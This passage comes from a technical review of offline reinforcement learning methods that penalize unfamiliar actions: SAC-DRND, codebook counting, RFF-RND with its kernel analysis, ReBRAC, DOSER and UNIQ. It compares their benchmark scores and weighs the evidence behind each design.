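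A count estimate can fail entirely far from the data. Lobel and colleagues found that their network tends to output values near 0 for states very unlike its training data, which makes those states look familiar. They corrected this by adding a fixed random network to the output. DRND's distance bonus serves the same purpose, since the predictor is unlikely to match the mean of the random networks on states it wasn't trained on.

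### A better count is a worse penalty

Yang and colleagues also measured the two bonuses separately. After training, the divergence from 1/√n was 0.040 for the count bonus, 0.070 for the distance bonus and 0.052 for the combination. The count bonus therefore tracks counts best. As a penalty on the medium datasets, however, it did far worse than the distance bonus:

| Weight w on the distance bonus | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Average |
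|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (count bonus only) | 54.0 | 65.3 | 0.0 | 39.8 |
| 0.1 | 42.3 | 67.5 | 3.1 | 37.6 |
| 0.5 | 85.5 | 67.3 | 27.6 | 60.1 |
| 0.9 | 98.5 | 68.6 | 94.7 | 87.2 |
| 1 (distance bonus only) | 91.9 | 67.1 | 93.0 | 84.0 |

The limits in the code may explain the failure. The count bonus is flat wherever the ratio exceeds 1, so it provides no gradient to guide an actor that has strayed back to the data. The ratio is also 0 wherever f = −μ, however unfamiliar the input. If the penalty coefficient stayed the same for every w, scale may explain part of the failure. Whatever the cause, most of SAC-DRND's performance comes from the distance bonus, and the count bonus adds about 3 points.

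### Scores over ten seeds

SAC-DRND keeps SAC-RND's bilinear and FiLM layers and uses ten random networks with w = 0.9. Over ten seeds, it averaged 86.0 on the 18 locomotion datasets and 76.0 on AntMaze. Yang and colleagues compare these scores with the rerun of SAC-RND, which trained for a third as many steps and scored 82.6 and 60.9. SAC-RND's original runs were as long as SAC-DRND's and scored 85.2 and 76.6, so the improvement in the average may be close to zero.

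The gain in consistency is clearer. On the six AntMaze datasets, the standard deviation between runs averages 4.9 points for SAC-DRND, 13.8 for the original SAC-RND runs and 20.7 for the rerun. Averaging several random networks probably explains much of this, because one poor network then has less effect on the score. When Yang and colleagues varied N on the medium datasets, the average score rose from 83.4 with one network to 87.0 with ten and stayed there with twenty. On Hopper, the standard deviation fell from 8.4 with one network to 1.1 with ten and 0.6 with twenty. The extra networks need no training, and the running time hardly changed.

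On the hand manipulation tasks, SAC-DRND averaged 23.5, almost twice SAC-RND's 12.9 but below plain imitation's 36.7. On the expert data for moving a ball, SAC-DRND scored 10.1 and imitation scored 101.3. A better estimate of familiarity evidently did not fix whatever goes wrong on these tasks.

SAC-DRND's penalty coefficients still need tuning. On the locomotion tasks they range from 0.05 to 15 for the actor and from 0.05 to 20 for the critic. On AntMaze the critic's coefficient is between 0.001 and 0.01 and the actor's between 0.5 and 5, so the penalty works almost entirely through the actor. In the appendix's tests of nearby coefficients on six datasets, the score moved by less than 6 points on four of them. On Walker2d's medium-expert data, raising the critic's coefficient from 20 to 25 cut the score from 109.6 to 85.2, and on its full-replay data, lowering the coefficient from 3 to 1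 cut it from 109.6 to 61.3.

Yang and colleagues also estimated the best score a user could expect after testing policies trained with randomly chosen settings in the simulator. On locomotion tasks, it was 69.9 with one policy (standard deviation 30), 82.5 with five and 85.3 with twenty.

### Counting through a learned codebook

Another way to count continuous state-action pairs is to sort them into bins and count the pairs in each bin. A plain grid would have too many bins, since Walker2d's states and actions together have 23 dimensions and dividing each into ten intervals would make 10²³ bins. Chen and colleagues instead learn the bins with a vector-quantized variational autoencoder (VQVAE), which rounds its internal code to entries from a learned list, the codebook.

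An encoder turns each state-action pair into 64 numbers and splits them into four parts. Each part has its own codebook of 256 vectors, and the method replaces the part with the label of the nearest vector. It then counts how often each sequence of four labels occurs. To save memory, it stores the counts in a counting Bloom filter, a shared array in which each sequence increments several counters and the smallest of them serves as its count.

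The penalty is β ln(t)/√n, where t is the training step and β the penalty coefficient. Chen and colleagues want it to be large early and small later, but ln(t) grows. Between steps 1,000 and 1,000,000, the penalty doubles for any sequence whose count n stays the same, and it shrinks only if the count rises fast enough. Labels change in jumps, so a count gives the actor no gradient. The method therefore trains the critic directly on the policy's own actions, with a target of Q minus the penalty and a floor of 0, much as pessimistic bootstrapping does. This avoids the problem that made the first SAC-RND designs fail, which was that the actor could not reduce the penalty by gradient descent.

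Ordinary codebook training moves only the vector nearest to each input, so vectors that start too far from the inputs stay unused. Chen and colleagues use fuzzy C-means clustering, which moves every vector, the closer ones more. This raised the share of vectors in use from about 60 percent to nearly 100. On HalfCheetah's expert data, training failed to converge without fuzzy clustering, or with only one or two codebooks. One codebook has 256 labels for a million pairs, or about 4,000 pairs per label, so an unrecorded action will usually share its label with many recorded ones. Four codebooks allow 4.3 billion label sequences and did about as well as eight.

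The number of codebooks decides which actions count as the same. The nearest vector may be far away, so a very unusual action can still be assigned a common sequence. Chen and colleagues don't test whether this happens. They use the autoencoder's training loss to detect altered actions, and they test counting accuracy in a small grid world where states and actions are already discrete.

On 15 locomotion datasets the method averaged 83.3 over five seeds, compared with 82.3 for SAC-RND's original scores and 78.5 for GPC-SAC, an earlier grid-cell counting method. Chen and colleagues did not compare it with SAC-DRND, whose published scores on the same datasets average 83.1. The method's runs were less consistent, with standard deviations of 12 points on Hopper's medium data and 19 on its medium-expert data. It did much better than SAC-DRND on the hand tasks where both were tested, averaging 102.9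 against 62.5 on the expert data for the pen, hammer and door, though GPC-SAC reached 105.1. Chen and colleagues report no AntMaze results.

SAC-DRND used 0.20 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 1.30 for GPC-SAC and 0.81 for CQL, and its memory use does not grow with the size of the state and action. It took 0.56 milliseconds per step, compared with 0.46 for GPC-SAC. These times come from running the finished policy in the simulator, so they don't show how much time the counting adds to training.

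## RFF-RND: low error on unfamiliar inputs

A random-network penalty works only if the predictor has high error on unfamiliar inputs. Sometimes the predictor instead reproduces the random network's output for an action it never trained on, so the error is close to zero and the agent subtracts almost nothing from that action's value. Jeong and colleagues call this overgeneralization. Burda and colleagues saw no sign of it with images of digits, but Nikulin and colleagues sometimes saw it with short vectors of states and actions when the predictor was larger than the random network. Jeong and colleagues show that it can also happen when the two networks have the same architecture. Their remedy, RFF-RND, replaces the random network with random waves whose scale the designer chooses.

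### A hole in the data

Jeong and colleagues trained ordinary RND on points along a circle in the plane and computed its error across the plane. The error was high in parts of the region outside the circle, but in the middle, far from every training point, it was about as low as on the circle.

They use this example to motivate a criterion for a good novelty score. Every input within some small distance of a recorded input should score below one threshold, and every input beyond some larger distance from all recorded inputs should score above a higher threshold. The low score in the middle of the circle violates this criterion, however high the score is elsewhere.

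The error is low in the middle of the circle because a network with random weights usually computes a smooth function, so its output there is close to the average of its outputs around the circle. The predictor is smooth in a similar way, and once it matches the random network on the circle, it gives about the same average in the middle. If both networks were linear, matching at three points on the circle would make the error zero in the whole plane.

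An offline dataset can have the same kind of hole. Suppose the delivery robot's log shows it passing a pillar only by steering hard left or hard right, each worth 1. Steering straight ahead lies between the two and hits the pillar. The critic is also a smooth function, so it probably assigns steering straight a value of about 1. If the RND error is also low for that action, the penalty does not correct this overestimate.

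### Two kernels

The theory of very wide networks makes this argument precise. It describes a network using two kernels, which are functions that take two inputs and return a number measuring how closely the inputs are related.

The first kernel, κ, describes networks before training. It is the covariance between a network's outputs at two inputs, taken over random draws of the weights. When κ is high, a random network's output at one input is a good predictor of its output at the other. The second is the neural tangent kernel, Θ, which came up in the analysis of critics with shared targets. It measures how much a training step on one input changes the output at another.

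In a network of ordinary size, Θ depends on the random weights and changes during training. As the layers become infinitely wide, it approaches a fixed function that training no longer changes, and the trained network then has an exact formula. Let X be the list of recorded inputs and Y their labels. For a new input x, the kernel gives one weight for each recorded input:

$$A(x) = \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}.$$

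A network that starts as g₀ and trains until it fits the labels ends up as

$$g(x) = g_0(x) + A(x)\big[Y - g_0(X)\big].$$

The bracket contains the corrections that training has to make at the recorded inputs, and the output at x changes by their weighted sum.

### RND error as ensemble variance

Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, apply this formula to RND. The labels are the random network's outputs, f(X). If e₀ is the difference between the predictor and the random network before training, the difference after training is

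$$e(x) = e_0(x) - A(x)\,e_0(X).$$

Now consider a deep ensemble, whose networks all train on the same labels. The formula for a trained network splits member j's output into two parts:

$$A(x)\,Y + \big[g_j(x) - A(x)\,g_j(X)\big],$$

where gⱼ is the member before training. The first part is the same for every member, so all the disagreement comes from the bracket, which has the same form as the RND error. The only difference is that e₀ is the difference of two independent random networks and therefore has twice the variance of one. If the predictor, the random network and the ensemble members all have the same architecture, the expected squared RND error is thus exactly twice the ensemble's variance at every input. The factor of two makes no practical difference, because the penalty coefficient absorbs it.

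Suppose there is one recorded input and random networks have variance 1 at every input. Let c be the correlation between their outputs at the recorded input and at a new input x, and let a be the weight A(x). The ensemble variance at x is 1 − 2ac + a². With a = c = 0.9 it is 0.19, and with a = c = 0.3 it is 0.91, so the score rises as the new input becomes less related to the recorded one.

In practice, RND uses one pair of networks with many outputs. Zanger and colleagues prove that in the infinite-width limit these outputs are independent, even though they share all the hidden layers. Half the average squared error over K outputs then has the same distribution as the variance of K + 1 separately trained networks. With 32 outputs, this estimate of the true variance is typically off by about 25 percent, compared with about 47 percent for an ensemble of ten networks. They tested the equivalence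 on a small problem with 10 training points, where the gap between an ensemble of 512 networks and one RND pair with 512 outputs shrank sharply as they widened the layers.

The outputs of a real network share learned features, so they are not fully independent. When Ghasemipour and colleagues trained critics with shared layers instead of separate networks, the agents failed in most AntMaze settings. The equivalence therefore probably overstates how well RND works at ordinary widths.

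### Coverage, not value

The labels Y appear only in the part of the formula that all ensemble members share, so the variance does not depend on them. Suppose two logs have the same states and actions, but the reward changes gradually with the steering angle in one and jumps in the other. The critic's errors between recorded angles would differ, but the RND penalty would be the same. The penalty measures how well the recorded inputs determine the output at x for a network with these kernels, not whether the critic's value at x is right.

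The result also doesn't make RND equivalent to an ensemble of critics, because the theorem's ensemble members all fit one fixed set of labels. In MSG, each critic has its own bootstrapped targets, so the spread of the critics includes uncertainty about later states. RND captures only the part of that spread that comes from random initial weights at the current step.

Matching an ensemble doesn't guarantee detecting unfamiliar inputs either. In a small regression experiment, *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) fitted an ensemble of plain networks to 11 points on a line. The networks agreed almost everywhere, including far from the data. The paper addressed this by adding a fixed random network to each member.

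### What falls outside the theorem

Zanger and colleagues assume infinite width, training on the whole dataset at once in infinitely small steps, and identical architectures. The first two assumptions are idealizations that every real agent violates. The third depends on the design, and most successful versions of RND violate it as well:

- SAC-RND has a FiLM layer in its random network, which helps the actor reduce the penalty, and a bilinear layer in its predictor.
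- SAC-DRND trains its predictor on outputs drawn from several random networks, as Yang and colleagues proposed in order to estimate counts.
- RFF-RND has no random network.

A more general theorem in the same paper gives the variance of the error when the predictor and the random network have different kernels, but this variance no longer equals that of an ensemble.

One change to the random network makes the theory stronger. Zanger and colleagues build the predictor's target from the predictor's own gradients at its starting weights, multiplied by a second set of random weights. The variance of the error is then

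$$\Theta(x,x) - \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,\Theta(X,x),$$

which is the uncertainty of an exact Bayesian learner whose prior is the tangent kernel. If one adds observation noise with variance 1, standard matrix algebra turns this expression into φᵀΛ⁻¹φ, where φ is the network's gradient at x. That is the square of the penalty of pessimistic value iteration for linear problems, without the factor β. So there is a version of RND that computes a provably sound penalty for critics that behave like linear models in fixed features. Zanger and colleagues tested it only on the small regression problem, and deep critics learn their features.

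### The cross-kernel formula

Jeong and colleagues use the same theory to find out when the error is too low. They let the random network have any kernel k, and they treat the predictor as if it started at zero, which removes the contribution of its own starting weights. As the number of outputs grows, the RND error at x approaches

$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - 2A(x)\,k(X,x) + A(x)\,k(X,X)\,A(x)^\top.$$

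They call this the cross-kernel residual variance, because k comes from the random network and the weights A(x) come from the predictor. Here A(x) is Θ(x,X)(Θ(X,X) + λI)⁻¹, where a small ridge λ keeps the matrix invertible. The error is low when the predictor's weights are also good for guessing the random network's output.

The circle shows how this works. Take a circle of radius 1 with many recorded points, and suppose the predictor's output in the middle is the plain average over the circle, so that all weights are equal and sum to 1. Let the random function have variance 1 and the Gaussian kernel

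$$k(x,x') = e^{-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/(2\alpha^2)},$$

where α is the bandwidth, the distance over which the function's values stay related. (This α is not the penalty coefficient.) The formula then gives these errors in the middle, on a scale where 1 is the error of a predictor that always outputs 0:

| Bandwidth α | Correlation between the middle and a point on the circle | Error in the middle |
|---|---|---|
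| 3 | 0.95 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.94 |

With a wide bandwidth, the random function is so smooth that its average over the circle nearly equals its value in the middle. Values on the circle give little information about the middle when the bandwidth is narrow, so the same predictor makes a large error there.

Such low errors are compatible with an earlier theoretical result that seems to rule them out. *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* proves that uncertainty estimates based on random functions never fall below the uncertainty of a hypothetical Bayesian learner. The formula is consistent with this, because the weights that minimize σ²(x) are those of an ideal learner who knows the kernel k, and any other weights give a higher error. But if the random function is smooth, the ideal learner is also nearly certain about the middle of the circle,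 so the estimate is conservative and still close to zero.

Averaging several random networks, as DRND does, doesn't solve the problem. The average of N independent networks has the kernel k/N. In the formula, this lowers σ²(x) by the same factor for every input, so σ²(x) in the hole stays as low relative to its surroundings as before. When Jeong and colleagues plotted DRND's score on two-dimensional shapes, its distance bonus looked much like ordinary RND's, and its count bonus did not reliably reveal holes.

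### Easy and hard patterns

To decide what the random function should look like, Jeong and colleagues break the error into modes. A mode is a pattern of values over the recorded inputs that the predictor learns independently of the others. Mathematically, it is an eigenvector uᵢ of the matrix Θ(X,X), and its eigenvalue λᵢ measures how easily the predictor learns it. For evenly spaced points on a circle, the modes are waves around the circle, and the slow waves are typically the easy ones. The expected squared error along a mode, per output, is

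$$\left(\frac{\lambda}{\lambda_i + \lambda}\right)^2 \times\; u_i^\top k(X,X)\,u_i.$$

The first factor is the predictor's filter, the share of the pattern that remains in the error after training. The second is the target power, or how strongly the random function contains the pattern. With a ridge penalty of 0.1, a pattern with eigenvalue 1 keeps (0.1/1.1)², or 0.8 percent, of its power, while one with eigenvalue 0.01 keeps (0.1/0.11)², or 83 percent.

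If a random function has 99 percent of its power in the easy mode and 1 percent in the hard one, the remaining error is 0.016 of the total power. If the power is split evenly, the error is 0.42, about 25 times as much. Standard RND is close to the uneven case because the predictor and the random network usually have the same architecture and therefore similar kernels, so the random network mostly contains the patterns that the predictor learns best.

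This split describes the error on recorded inputs, where a penalty should be low, so a large remaining error there is not an advantage in itself. Ordinary RND training has no ridge, and without one the filter removes every mode. Early stopping is a more realistic explanation for any remaining error. In the infinite-width theory, the error along a mode shrinks as e^(−λᵢt) with training time t, so the hard modes are those the predictor learns slowly. On the locomotion tasks, Jeong and colleagues train the predictor with a learning rate of one millionth, so some error along these modes probably remains.

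They extend the argument to unrecorded inputs in two ways. First, they state that the same structure governs the error there because k describes the random function everywhere, but their proof for waves covers only recorded points. The second argument is better and uses the cross-kernel formula. Far from the data, a narrow kernel makes k(X,x) almost zero, so the middle term nearly vanishes. The last term cannot be negative, so the error is at least about k(x,x), the full variance of the random function.

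### Waves instead of a network

Choosing the power of each mode directly would require the predictor's kernel, which is unknown for a real network. Jeong and colleagues therefore use a random function whose kernel they can set without knowing the predictor. Each output of their target is a cosine wave,

$$f_j(x) = \sqrt{2}\,\cos(\omega_j^\top x + b_j),$$

with a random direction and frequency ωⱼ, drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1/α in each dimension, and a random shift bⱼ. Such waves are known as random Fourier features (RFF). Averaged over the random draws, the product of a wave's values at two inputs is exactly the Gaussian kernel with bandwidth α. A small α gives fast waves, which put more power into patterns that the predictor finds hard. The predictor remains an ordinary network.

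The target is also small. For Walker2d, whose state and action together have 23 numbers, a target with 128 waves consists of 3,072 fixed numbers. On a two-dimensional example with 150 points, the correlation between the measured error and the formula's prediction was about 0.65 when the target had 4 waves and about 0.97 when it had 64. Three other kernels that decay with distance gave almost the same results as the Gaussian, which suggests that the decay matters more than its exact shape.

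RFF-RND may also share the property that made SAC-RND work. Nikulin and colleagues put SAC-RND's FiLM layer in the random network, so SAC-RND changes the kernels of both networks. Jeong and colleagues mistakenly describe it as an ordinary random network with a FiLM layer in the predictor, so their tests of predictors with gating, bilinear and FiLM layers do not test SAC-RND.

Putting FiLM in the random network matters because it changes k. If a random network concatenates state and action, the covariance in its first layer is a similarity between states plus a similarity between actions. With FiLM, the state multiplies the action's features, so the covariance contains the product of the two similarities. The Gaussian kernel is also such a product, since

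$$e^{-(\lVert s-s'\rVert^2+\lVert a-a'\rVert^2)/(2\alpha^2)} = e^{-\lVert s-s'\rVert^2/(2\alpha^2)}\; e^{-\lVert a-a'\rVert^2/(2\alpha^2)}.$$

The state shifts the phase of each wave, so it can reverse the effect of a change in the action. This may be why RFF-RND works without FiLM. Running the actor-only experiment from SAC-RND with the wave target would test this.

### Scores

SAC-RFF-RND adds the penalty to SAC as log(1 + error), which keeps very large errors from dominating. Jeong and colleagues ran ten seeds for three million steps, with 100 test episodes per seed, and took the other methods' scores from earlier papers. The table also includes SAC-RND's original scores. ReBRAC is an agent that doesn't use a novelty score.

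| Method | Locomotion, 18 datasets | AntMaze, 6 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| SAC-RFF-RND | 87.8 | 76.6 |
| SAC-DRND | 85.9 | 76.0 |
| SAC-RND, original | 85.2 | 76.6 |
| SAC-RND, rerun | 82.5 | 61.0 |
| ReBRAC | 81.4 | 76.9 |
| CQL | 73.6 | 50.6 |

Jeong and colleagues compare their method with the shorter rerun of SAC-RND, over which it gains 5.3 points on locomotion. Against the original runs, it gains 2.6 points on locomotion and shows no gain on AntMaze.

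RFF-RND's average locomotion score is 1.9 points higher than SAC-DRND's. This lead is about ten times its standard error, so variation between seeds doesn't explain it. RFF-RND scored higher on 13 of the 18 datasets. Almost a third of the lead comes from the Walker2d medium-replay dataset, where RFF-RND scored 101.7 and SAC-DRND scored 91.0.

### Choosing the bandwidth

The bandwidth is a second setting to tune, in addition to the penalty coefficient. For locomotion, Jeong and colleagues searched five coefficients and three bandwidths and chose the best pair for each dataset. On ten datasets they chose a bandwidth of 3, the largest they tried, so an even wider one might have done better. On the three random datasets, the average score rose from 23.3 at a bandwidth of 0.5 to 27.4 at 2. These agents did better with wide bandwidths, although in theory narrow ones are better for exposing holes.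 This may be because narrow bandwidths give noisy scores, as the two-dimensional plots show, and an actor has difficulty following a noisy slope. Exploring agents, by contrast, took about 76 percent longer to reach a 50 percent success rate on simulated robot-arm tasks with a bandwidth of 2 than with 1.

The AntMaze settings are hard to reconcile with the theory. The search covered 160 combinations per dataset, and on three of the six datasets the chosen bandwidth was 0.001. At that value, the target's outputs for two inputs 0.003 apart have a correlation of 0.01. In effect, each recorded input then has its own random label, which the predictor can't infer from neighboring inputs, so the error is probably about the same for familiar and unfamiliar actions. On one of these datasets the coefficients were also tiny, at 0.001 for the actor and 0.0002 for the critic. A nearly constant penalty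 with so little weight can hardly affect the actor, and the good scores on these mazes may come from other parts of the agent. A run without the penalty would show whether they do.

Jeong and colleagues also offer a rule for setting the bandwidth α from the data. It rescales every state and action dimension to the same spread, then sets α to a fraction of the median distance between pairs of recorded inputs. A fraction of one half did about as well as the best bandwidth from the search on 10 of 17 locomotion datasets. Trying both one half and one third was enough for 14 datasets, and adding one fifth covered all 17. For 23 independent dimensions with a spread of 1, the median distance is about 6.8, so the three candidates are roughly 3.4, 2.3 and 1.4, close to the original search range. The rule therefore doesn't reduce the number of runs on these robots, but it gives a starting point for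 data on a different scale. The penalty coefficient still needs its own search.

A narrow bandwidth also makes the score sensitive to noise in the inputs. Suppose an observation contains q irrelevant numbers, each with random noise of standard deviation σ. Jeong and colleagues calculate that the average correlation between the target's outputs for two observations of the same underlying state is

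$$\left(1 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{\alpha^2}\right)^{-q/2}.$$

With four noisy input dimensions and σ = 1, the expected kernel similarity between two observations of the same state is 0.67 at a bandwidth of 3 but only 0.11 at a bandwidth of 1. At the narrower bandwidth, a state that appears many times in the data still looks new each time, so an offline agent would avoid good, familiar actions there. RND's fixed random network makes the prediction target deterministic, but the inputs can still be noisy. Widening the bandwidth suppresses the noise but also blurs real differences between states. Jeong and colleagues suggest a separate, wider bandwidth for the noisy dimensions, which requires knowing which ones they are.

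## ReBRAC and selective penalties

Most of the agents described so far penalize unfamiliar actions in general and differ mainly in how they measure unfamiliarity. Later results cast doubt on both the importance of the measure and the general penalty. An agent that measures only the distance to the recorded action does about as well on several benchmarks, and some newer methods do not penalize unfamiliar actions that they predict to be useful.

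### Distance to the recorded action

Tarasov and colleagues, who reran SAC-RND as a baseline, were testing their own agent, ReBRAC. It builds on TD3+BC. For a recorded transition, ReBRAC's actor maximizes

$$Q(s,\pi(s)) - \beta_1 \lVert \pi(s) - a \rVert^2,$$

and its critics train towards

$$r + \gamma\big[Q(s',a') - \beta_2 \lVert a' - \hat a' \rVert^2\big].$$

Here a is the action recorded in state s, a′ is the actor's choice in the next state, and â′ is the action recorded there. ReBRAC applies its two penalties in the same places that TD3-CVAE applies its bonus, but it estimates no uncertainty and trains no extra network.

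Squared distance is a crude measure of familiarity. An action recorded a thousand times and an action recorded once both get a penalty of 0. The penalty also pulls the actor towards the average of the recorded actions, which can be unfamiliar. In the earlier example of a robot that always steers hard left (−1) or hard right (+1) around a pillar, the average penalty for steering angle x is x² + 1. This is lowest at x = 0, which steers the robot into the pillar.

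ReBRAC's other changes are unrelated to familiarity. Its networks have three hidden layers instead of two, its critics use layer normalization, and it trains on batches of 1,024 transitions for locomotion. For AntMaze, Tarasov and colleagues raised the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999. An AntMaze episode can last 1,000 steps, and a reward that far away has a weight of about 0.00004 with a discount factor of 0.99 and 0.37 with 0.999.

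They chose the two coefficients for each dataset using four seeds, then trained ten new ones for the final scores:

| Method | Locomotion, 18 datasets | AntMaze, 6 datasets | Hand manipulation, 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC, tuned | 70.3 | 28.7 | 49.9 |
| CQL | 73.6 | 50.6 | 40.3 |
| SAC-RND, rerun | 82.6 | 60.9 | 12.9 |
| SAC-DRND | 86.0 | 76.0 | 23.5 |
| ReBRAC | 81.2 | 76.8 | 58.6 |

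### Where the gains come from

Tarasov and colleagues removed ReBRAC's features one at a time and averaged four seeds:

| Version | Locomotion | AntMaze | Hand manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| full ReBRAC | 80.6 | 75.3 | 58.0 |
| no critic penalty | 81.1 | 72.2 | 56.9 |
| one coefficient for actor and critic | 79.8 | 76.9 | 56.7 |
| no actor penalty | 22.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| no layer normalization | 59.2 | 0.0 | 25.1 |
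| two hidden layers | 78.5 | 18.1 | 59.0 |
| discount factor of 0.99 | unchanged | 21.0 | unchanged |

ReBRAC needs the actor's penalty, but the critic's makes little difference. This is probably because an actor held close to the recorded actions rarely chooses an unfamiliar next action a′, so few extrapolated values enter the critic's targets. The critic penalty matters more in MoMo, which lost 10 points on locomotion without it.

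Layer normalization matters almost as much as the actor's penalty and probably addresses the same problem, since it keeps the critic's output from growing without limit as an action moves away from the data. But TD3+BC scored only 35.6 on AntMaze with layer normalization and 44.1 with an extra layer, both far below full ReBRAC. Large batches helped ReBRAC on locomotion but cut its AntMaze score from 75.3 to 41.0.

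ReBRAC beats TD3+BC by 11 points on locomotion and 48 on AntMaze with essentially the same measure of familiarity. SAC-RND beats CQL by 9 points on locomotion, but it shares ReBRAC's design changes, which can produce a gain of that size by themselves. Its lead is therefore little evidence about the value of random networks.

On locomotion, the later random-network agents SAC-DRND and SAC-RFF-RND lead ReBRAC by about 5 and 7 points. Both trained for three times as many steps, which may explain part of the lead, since SAC-RND scored 2.6 points more in its longer runs. Tuning effort probably doesn't explain it. If a user tests one policy with randomly chosen settings, the expected locomotion score is 62.0 for ReBRAC and 69.9 for SAC-DRND, and with twenty policies the scores are 76.0 and 85.3. The advantage disappears on AntMaze, and on the hand tasks ReBRAC scores more than twice as much as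 SAC-DRND. Swapping the two penalties within one agent, with everything else fixed, would show how much the novelty score adds.

Another method without an uncertainty estimate supports the same reading. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Penalized Action Noise Injection* (Oh and Lee, 2025) adds random noise to each recorded action a to get a nearby action ã, and trains the critic on ã with the usual target minus ‖ã − a‖². Added to TD3, this averaged 82.1 on locomotion and 77.7 on AntMaze over five seeds, and training took 3 percent longer. The method also corrected the critic directly. On Hopper's medium data, TD3+BC's critic valued a uniformly random action above the recorded one 38 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the new critic.

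This penalty can handle the pillar because it acts on the critic. If steering left and right are both worth 1, driving straight gets a target of 1 − 1 = 0 from either recorded action. With little noise, the values of left and right stay near 1. With too much noise, each side also gets many targets of 1 − 4 = −3 from the opposite action. With Gaussian noise of variance 2 or more, driving straight has the highest value. Oh and Lee describe this merging of separate actions and reduce it with a mixture of noise levels, but the best overall noise level still depends on the dataset.

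### Harmful and useful unfamiliar actions

A penalty on all unfamiliar actions also suppresses the ones that would improve on the data. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, try to separate those actions from the rest with an agent called DOSER. It detects unfamiliar actions with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data. DOSER adds noise to an action, and the network tries to recover the original from the noisy action and the state. The score is the distance between the original and recovered actions. An action is out-of-distribution (OOD) if its score exceeds a chosen percentile of the scores on the recorded data, so at the 99th percentile one recorded action in a hundred would also count as OOD.

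In the pillar example, this can work better than an autoencoder when the noise is small, but not when it is large. Suppose the network removes noise as well as possible. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the network moves a noisy action towards −1 or +1, and the average error is about 0.07 for a recorded action and 0.75 for driving straight. If the standard deviation is 3, the network can't tell which side the action came from, so it returns something near the average, 0. The errors are then about 0.9 for a recorded action and 0.25 for driving straight, so the unrecorded action wrongly gets the lower error. DOSER draws its noise level at random from the training schedule, so the quality of its score depends on the share of low levels in that schedule.

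Wang and colleagues compared four detectors on a small task where an agent moves along a line: the diffusion model, an ensemble of dynamics models, a conditional autoencoder like TD3-CVAE's, and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and measures how much its predictions vary. The diffusion model separated familiar from unfamiliar actions across the whole task. The autoencoder came second, while the ensemble often rated unfamiliar actions as familiar. But in such a simple environment, the dynamics models may agree about an unrecorded step because they predict it correctly, as Lu and colleagues suggested for larger tasks. On the simulated robots, the diffusion model beat the autoencoder on every dataset tested. Wang and colleagues did not test a random-network score.

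Once DOSER has detected an OOD action, a learned dynamics model predicts the next state. A second diffusion model checks whether that state resembles the recorded ones. If it does, the agent compares its value with the value of the state that follows the best familiar action, which it picks from ten samples of the behavior model. The OOD action counts as beneficial if its next state is familiar and worth at least as much. Otherwise it counts as detrimental, and the critic trains towards the lowest possible return. For a beneficial action the target is

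$$\eta\,\big[Q(s,a_{\text{id}}) + V(s'_{\text{ood}}) - V(s'_{\text{id}})\big],$$

where a_id is the best familiar action, the two next states follow the OOD action and a_id, and η is a number below 1.

This target leaves out the immediate reward, so an action that wastes a lot of energy but leads to a good state would count as beneficial. A larger problem is that the rule relies on a dynamics model for actions the model never trained on. If the delivery robot's model predicts that driving on from the top of the stairs leads to another stretch of corridor, the next state looks familiar and the agent may raise the value of the fatal action. MOPO and MOReL guard against such mistakes by measuring uncertainty about each prediction, but DOSER uses a single model and has no such check. Wang and colleagues prove a bound on the loss that shrinks with the errors of the detector and the dynamics model,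 but they assume that the policy's deviation is proportional to those errors.

DOSER averaged 93.2 over four seeds on the nine medium, medium-replay and medium-expert locomotion datasets. The best earlier method in the comparison, A2PR, scored 93.0. Published scores on the same datasets average 92.9 for EDAC, 92.5 for SAC-DRND and 88.5 for ReBRAC. DOSER averaged 83.6 on two pen-spinning datasets, while ReBRAC scored 97.7.

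A more informative comparison is with a version of DOSER that gives every OOD action the lowest possible value, which averaged 91.6 points. Exempting beneficial actions from this penalty raised the average to 92.1, and adding the bonus for them raised it to 93.2. The 1.6-point gain is several times its standard error, but Wang and colleagues kept the other settings fixed across the versions, which probably favors the full method. Selectivity therefore helps a little on these tasks, and the choice of penalty strength and detection threshold still depends on the dataset.

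### Calibrating disagreement

If a penalty's scale varied less between tasks, one setting might work for all of them. *UNIQ* attempts this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses errors on held-out data to set a threshold with a guarantee. The agent extends IQL, which learns a state's value from the recorded actions alone. IQL estimates this value with an expectile, a weighted average that moves from the mean towards the maximum as τ rises from 0.5 to 1. If half of the recorded actions in a state are worth 0 and half are worth 1, the estimate equals τ, so a lower τ is more pessimistic.

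The agent trains several value networks and uses their standard deviation σ(s) as its measure of uncertainty. It holds out a fifth of the transitions and computes, for each one, how far the networks' average is from satisfying the recursion for values:

$$e_i = \big| r_i + \gamma \bar V(s'_i) - \bar V(s_i) \big|.$$

The threshold q is roughly the 90th percentile of these errors. With nine held-out transitions, q would be the largest of the nine errors. The error of a tenth transition from the same source is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks, so the probability that it exceeds q is at most 10 percent. This holds for any distribution of errors.

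The agent then divides the disagreement by q to get u(s) = σ(s)/q, and uses u(s) to set τ for each state. In the most common configuration, τ ranges from 0.5 to 0.9. It is 0.87 at u = 0.5, 0.70 at u = 1 and 0.53 at u = 1.5.

The guarantee covers the errors eᵢ, but the agent uses q to scale a different quantity, the disagreement σ. Because q is the same for every state, dividing by it changes the units of σ but not the ranking of states. A state still looks certain if all the networks make the same mistake on it. *UNIQ* describes q as a global scale factor and makes no guarantee for individual states.

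The calibration also doesn't remove the need for tuning. The critic's target subtracts κσ from the next state's value. κ is 0 on two of the nine locomotion datasets and 0.5 on the other seven. In a test with one seed, raising κ from 0 to 1 on Hopper's medium-replay data cut the score from 58.1 to 13.7.

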